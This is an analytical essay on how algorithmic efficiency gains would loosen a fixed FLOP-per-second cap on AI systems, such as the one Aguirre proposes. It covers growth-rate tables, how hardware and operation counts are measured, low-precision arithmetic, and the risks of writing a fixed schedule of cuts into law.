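The essay grew out of Aguirre's *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), and earlier versions used a lower cap, 10 petaFLOP/s (10^16 FLOP/s), as an example. Aguirre estimated that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to process text as fast as a person, and argued that people can't stay involved in a system that runs dramatically faster than they do. The 2025 cap is 10,000 times higher than the earlier one. At 3x a year, better algorithms would take more than eight years to loosen the old cap as much as that revision did.

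The estimate for human speed also looks too high. It relies partly on a leaked figure of 560 trillion FLOP per token for GPT-4. At two FLOP per active parameter, this would imply 280 trillion active parameters. Unconfirmed reports put the number at about 280 billion, which gives 0.56 trillion FLOP per token. Aguirre puts the speed of human thought at seven tokens a second. At that speed, GPT-4 would then need only about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and even the old cap was 2,500 times that.

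Aguirre's cap is "adjustable as appropriate". An international agency could lower it to compensate for better algorithms or raise it if that seemed safe, and would decide when and by how much. In a footnote, he cites research on image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI systems improved that fast, he writes, a computation limit would not be useful for very long.

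The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP but let existing AI models keep running in monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or other chips of equal capacity, in one place. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so for unmonitored users this rule works like a FLOP/s cap close to Aguirre's old one and loosens in the same way.

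Scher and colleagues would allow changes to the training thresholds after the treaty takes effect. They would also restrict research on AI algorithms, because models trained with the same computation keep getting more capable. The research restrictions are meant to prevent many of these efficiency gains, whereas Aguirre's agency would respond to gains by lowering the cap.

### The arithmetic

Let C be the cap in FLOP/s, F the FLOP needed for one task today, and g the factor by which F falls each year. The work possible under the cap is then

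tasks per second after t years = (C / F) × g^t

A system that needs k times the cap to run at full speed fits under it once g^t reaches k, so

years until it fits = ln k / ln g

To keep the possible work constant, the cap has to shrink by the factor g every year:

cap after t years = C / g^t

| Factor per year (g) | What the rate measures | Growth in work over five years | Years until a system 1,000 times over the cap fits | Cap that keeps work constant after five years, from 10^20 FLOP/s |
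|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Computation, best estimate | 243 times | 6.3 | 4.1 × 10^17 |
| 5x | Cost, low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range | 3,125 times | 4.3 | 3.2 × 10^16 |
| 10x | Cost, high end of the same range | 100,000 times | 3.0 | 1.0 × 10^15 |
| 13x | Cost, Epoch AI's average | about 371,000 times | 2.7 | 2.7 × 10^14 |

Only the 3x row is based on estimates of computation, though 5x is also within their plausible range. The other rows are based on what customers pay and are best read as upper bounds for a cap counted in FLOP, because cheaper chips, thinner margins and fuller use of each chip lower prices without reducing the number of operations. Computation could fall faster than price only if margins grew or chips became more expensive to use, which is unlikely to last for years.

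Appenzeller found a thousandfold price drop between GPT-3 and Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and the Llama model has 3.2 billion, so the FLOP per token fell only 55-fold. A regulator who relied on prices would have overestimated by a factor of 18 how much a FLOP/s cap had loosened for this level of performance.

The highest price estimates would be even more misleading. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, falls by a median of 73x a year. At that rate, a system 1,000 times over the cap would fit under it in 19 months. But with the same data, an average that gives more weight to the more precisely fitted trends is 32,000x a year, and leaving out one of the score levels reduces that average to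 27x. None of these figures separates changes in computation from changes in price.

A system that would exceed the cap at full speed can run more slowly instead. If it needs 1,000 times the permitted rate, an hour's work takes about six weeks. A rate cap by itself therefore never makes a task impossible, and the years in the table show when a system could run at its intended speed.

### What the extra room buys

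Take a model with 100 billion (10^11) active parameters, running at Aguirre's cap. It needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the most it can process is

10^20 / (2 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^8 tokens per second

If each person thinks at seven tokens a second, that matches the combined thinking speed of about 70 million people. The real figure would be lower because the two-FLOP rule leaves out the compute used for attention.

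If the FLOP needed per task fall 3x a year, the same cap allows 27 times as much equivalent work after three years, though not necessarily 27 times as many tokens. For example, developers might make the model a ninth of the size and train it to finish a task with a third of the tokens. The system would then process 4.5 billion tokens a second, each doing as much work as three did before.

An operator can use the extra room in several ways.

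- **More copies.** The operator can run 27 times as many copies of a system with the original ability. This suits work that divides easily, such as checking a large body of software for faults.
- **More speed.** Each copy can finish its tasks sooner. A model has to produce its tokens one after another, however, and memory speed limits how quickly it can do that, so a 27-fold saving in FLOP rarely makes a single copy 27 times faster.
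- **Longer reasoning.** Each copy can use more tokens on a problem, which may let it solve problems it would otherwise fail.

Under a fixed FLOP/s cap, an operator can divide efficiency gains among running more copies, finishing tasks faster and using more reasoning per task. A 27-fold gain would allow a threefold increase in all three. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if a new system needs 100 times as much computation per task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, or the same number at roughly a hundredth of the speed. If efficiency improved 3x a year, it would take a little over four years to restore the original number of copies.

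Longer reasoning can partly make up for less training compute. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, the best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP scored 70% on GPQA Diamond using 111,300 tokens. Those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. (He gives this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but a factor of 14 is about 1.2.) A 27-fold gain would more than offset the increase in tokens on this benchmark.

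This substitution has limits. In every period he examined, scores stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens, and models trained with more computation did better at any given token budget. But scores at a given token budget have risen over time, and on most benchmarks newer models can use more tokens before their scores level off. Models under a speed cap can therefore still become more capable, even if a separate cap stops training runs from getting larger.

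### What the cap counts

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes FLOP caps, which limit how many operations someone may use in a given period, from hardware caps, which limit the total capacity of the chips they may own and use. A hardware cap of 5,000 teraFLOP/s, for example, allows 5 H100s or 16 of the older A100s.

A system can exceed a FLOP/s cap when measured by its hardware's peak capacity but fall below it when measured by the operations it performs. Aguirre cites a leaked estimate that GPT-4 needed about 128 A100s to respond fast enough, with a combined peak of 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, four times his old cap of 10^16. But if those chips served one user at 20 tokens a second, without batching, most of their capacity would sit idle. They would perform only about 10^13 operations a second, almost 900 times less than the cap allows.

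A hardware cap is easier to check, because inspectors can count chips. Unlike a cap on operations performed, it also loosens when operators keep their chips busier. Raising the share of capacity in use from 10% to 40% quadruples the work done, as much as 15 months of better algorithms at 3x a year. A second quadrupling is impossible because use can't exceed 100% of capacity.

Some techniques allow more work under a hardware cap but less under a cap on operations. Speculative sampling, for example, makes better use of the chips but wastes operations on rejected drafts.

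Aguirre uses both measures. His formal definition divides the computation used to produce a system's next output by the time between outputs. For a model running steadily, he approximates this by the speed of the whole computing cluster. Besides measuring operations rather than capacity, the formal definition includes only computations that could have changed the output, so a million copies answering unrelated questions would each have their own limit. The cluster approximation would add them all together.

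If regulators used the formal definition, a company could run as many independent copies as it could afford, because the cap would restrict only single fast systems and groups of copies that share their results. That fits Aguirre's aim of limiting what one connected system can do, but the cap wouldn't limit the total amount of AI work in the economy.

His other limit, 10^27 FLOP, restricts how long a connected system can work on one output. A system running at 10^20 FLOP/s would reach it in about 116 days, or sooner once the model's training is included. The count stops when a person significantly changes the input, so regular human involvement would let the work continue.

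#### How to count low-precision arithmetic

A chip can do more operations per second if the operations use shorter numbers. The table gives roughly how many chips have a combined peak speed of 10^20 operations per second. The B200 is a newer Nvidia chip than the H100.

| Chip | Length of the numbers | Peak operations per second | Chips under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 1 × 10^15 | 100,000 |
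| H100 | 8-bit | 2 × 10^15 | 50,000 |
| B200 | 16-bit | 2.25 × 10^15 | 44,000 |
| B200 | 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^15 | 22,000 |
| B200 | 4-bit | 9 × 10^15 | 11,000 |

*Keep the Future Human* seems to mix arithmetic precisions when it equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or 100 B200s. The H100 figure matches the chip's 16-bit speed, while the B200 figure is close to its 4-bit speed. At 16-bit precision, reaching 10^18 FLOP/s would take about 440 B200s.

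If the law counts every operation equally, a switch from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers doesn't loosen the cap. If a 4-bit operation counts as a quarter of a 16-bit one, the same switch quadruples the work allowed. The gain is similar if the law rates each chip by its 16-bit speed but lets the operator use 4-bit numbers. This gain is also limited, because numbers can't get much shorter than 4 bits. An earlier version of Aguirre's essay suggested standardising on 16-bit operations and setting conversion factors for other precisions. The 2025 version leaves the details to a standards body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

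Defining a cap in FLOP can create a loophole. FLOP are floating-point operations, which use decimal numbers, but AI models can also run on whole numbers (integers). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes computation as commonly measured in "integer or floating-point operations". A law that named only floating-point operations might not cover a model running entirely on 8-bit integers.

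### Does a fixed number lose its meaning?

*Beyond the Threshold*, a forum post about compute rules, argues that "fixed thresholds against a moving target will always become outdated". Its main example is the EU's 10^25 FLOP training threshold, but the argument applies at least as well to a FLOP/s cap. If the cost of running a fixed capability falls 3x a year, a cap that nobody adjusts allows nine times as much work after two years and 81 times as much after four. The cap may loosen faster for a new capability, because costs tend to fall fastest just after a capability appears.

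Cheaper hardware lets more operators reach the cap, though it doesn't change how much work fits under it. On Aguirre's figures, 100 B200s cost about $5 million, so a system at the cap would need about $500 million of chips. He cites research finding that the cost of a given level of performance falls about 30% a year. At that rate, the chips for an equally powerful system would cost about $84 million after five years, and inspectors would have many more potential operators to watch.

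The opposing argument is that a fixed cap still restricts the most capable systems. Ord expects these systems to keep needing a lot of computation, even though longer reasoning weakens the link between a model's training computation and its capabilities. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model rises at least 3x a year. Suppose its computing needs also rise 3x a year, while those of any fixed capability fall 3x a year. If today's best system just fits under the cap, the best system five years from now would need 243 times the cap and take another five years to fit. Ten years from now, the best system allowed under the cap would only match the best unrestricted system from five years earlier, and the lag would keep growing by half a year every year.

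So the same cap can allow more capable AI over time while holding developers further below what they could build without it. Which effect matters depends on the cap's purpose. A government that wants to slow the arrival of new capabilities benefits from the growing gap. But Aguirre wants to keep AI below the level at which people can't control it. Unless someone lowers the cap, it only delays dangerous capabilities, and a ten-year delay wouldn't make them any safer.

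The cap also has to start low enough to restrict something. If Aguirre's cap counts operations performed, it would let a model of GPT-4's reported size process about 180 million tokens a second. Few individual systems are likely to come near that, so at first the cap would mostly affect huge groups of cooperating copies. If a system uses a thousandth of the cap today and its compute use triples every year, it will take more than six years to reach the cap. By then, a system with today's ability would need roughly a millionth of the cap. The cluster approximation would be much stricter, since a large company can have more than 100,000 H100s in one data centre.

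### Would a cap slow the efficiency gains?

The table assumes that a cap wouldn't affect g, but it might, because developers find new algorithms by running experiments and a cap could make some of those experiments impossible. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* calculates what share of past innovations would have fitted under caps of different sizes. It concludes that caps at the levels it considers may slow algorithmic progress.

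This method can overstate or understate a cap's effect. Researchers who had plenty of chips may have used more than they needed, so some innovations that exceeded the cap might have been possible under it. Other innovations that stayed within the cap might have depended on lessons from larger experiments. Either way, a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s is 20,000 times looser than the paper's example of 5,000 teraFLOP/s, and would allow almost any experiment on a small or medium-sized model.

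Aguirre's limit on total computation would probably slow efficiency gains more than his limit on speed would. Developers often improve small models by distilling large ones, and they can't distil a large model that is illegal. The essay's accounting rules also count the large model's training towards the small model's total. Distillation could still get around the speed cap if the large model was legal, because the small model would use few operations per token. Progress could also slow because companies would have less reason to invest in research if they couldn't sell the most powerful systems it made possible.

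A cap also gives companies more reason to reduce the computation each task needs, because an operator who halves the FLOP per task can run twice as many tasks under the same cap. Aguirre expected that a limit on training computation would lead companies to put their resources into improving models below it. He thought better algorithms, training methods and data could almost certainly produce considerably more capable systems with the same training computation.

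Little direct evidence shows which effect would be stronger, because no government has imposed such a cap. Even a modest slowdown would make a large difference. If g fell from 3x to 2x, the work possible under the cap would grow 32-fold in five years instead of 243-fold, and a system 1,000 times over the cap would need ten years to fit instead of 6.3. The research restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose could have a larger effect than either type of compute cap, but inspectors would find it much harder to detect someone testing an idea on a few chips than a large data centre.

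### Does the rate hold for five years?

The 3x estimate rests mainly on 20 months of prices for open-weight models, so a five-year forecast extends it to three times the length of the data. Some older evidence suggests that a similar rate can last. FLOP per token fell 55-fold between GPT-3, released in mid-2020, and Llama 3.2 3B, released in September 2024, or about 2.6x a year. The Llama model scored well above GPT-3 on MMLU, so a smaller model might have matched GPT-3, and the true rate may have been higher. But GPT-3's score was low, and the models needed only short answers to reach it.

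To see what kind of model each rate would require in the future, suppose a task takes a model with 100 billion active parameters today and the number of tokens stays the same.

| Factor per year | Active parameters needed after five years |
|---|---|
| 3x | 410 million |
| 5x | 32 million |
| 10x | 1 million |
| 13x | 270,000 |

A model with 410 million active parameters would be tiny by today's standards, but it could conceivably be enough for a narrow skill, especially if many more inactive parameters stored the facts it needed. The last two rows are not believable for general work. At the 2 to 4 bits per parameter that Li gives, a million parameters hold at most half a megabyte of information. Shorter reasoning could provide part of the saving, but even a hundredfold cut in tokens would leave the 10x row with only 100 million active parameters. This is another reason not to apply price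 declines to a FLOP/s cap over long periods.

Researchers disagree about how far models can shrink. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the ratio of models' actual size to the size that makes the best use of their training computation has been halving about every 15 months. He cites one estimate that shrinking models stops being worthwhile at about 30% of that size, and another study that shrank them much further without harming performance. A third study found that models below a certain size can't learn rare and complex tasks, however much data they are trained on.

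If the gains do run out, the total depends heavily on when. If the rate starts at 3x a year and its logarithm declines steadily to zero over five years, the work possible under the cap grows 16-fold, compared with 243-fold at a constant 3x. Uncertainty about the current rate matters even more. Over five years, a constant 2x gives 32-fold growth, while 6x gives about 7,800-fold.

These differences make it risky to write a fixed schedule of cuts into law. If a treaty lowered the cap 3x a year and the FLOP needed per task fell 5x a year, the cap would be 13 times too loose after five years. If the FLOP per task fell only 2x a year, the cap would be nearly eight times too tight. An agency could avoid most of this error by choosing a set of tasks, measuring each year how many operations the most efficient models need for them, and basing the next cut on the result.
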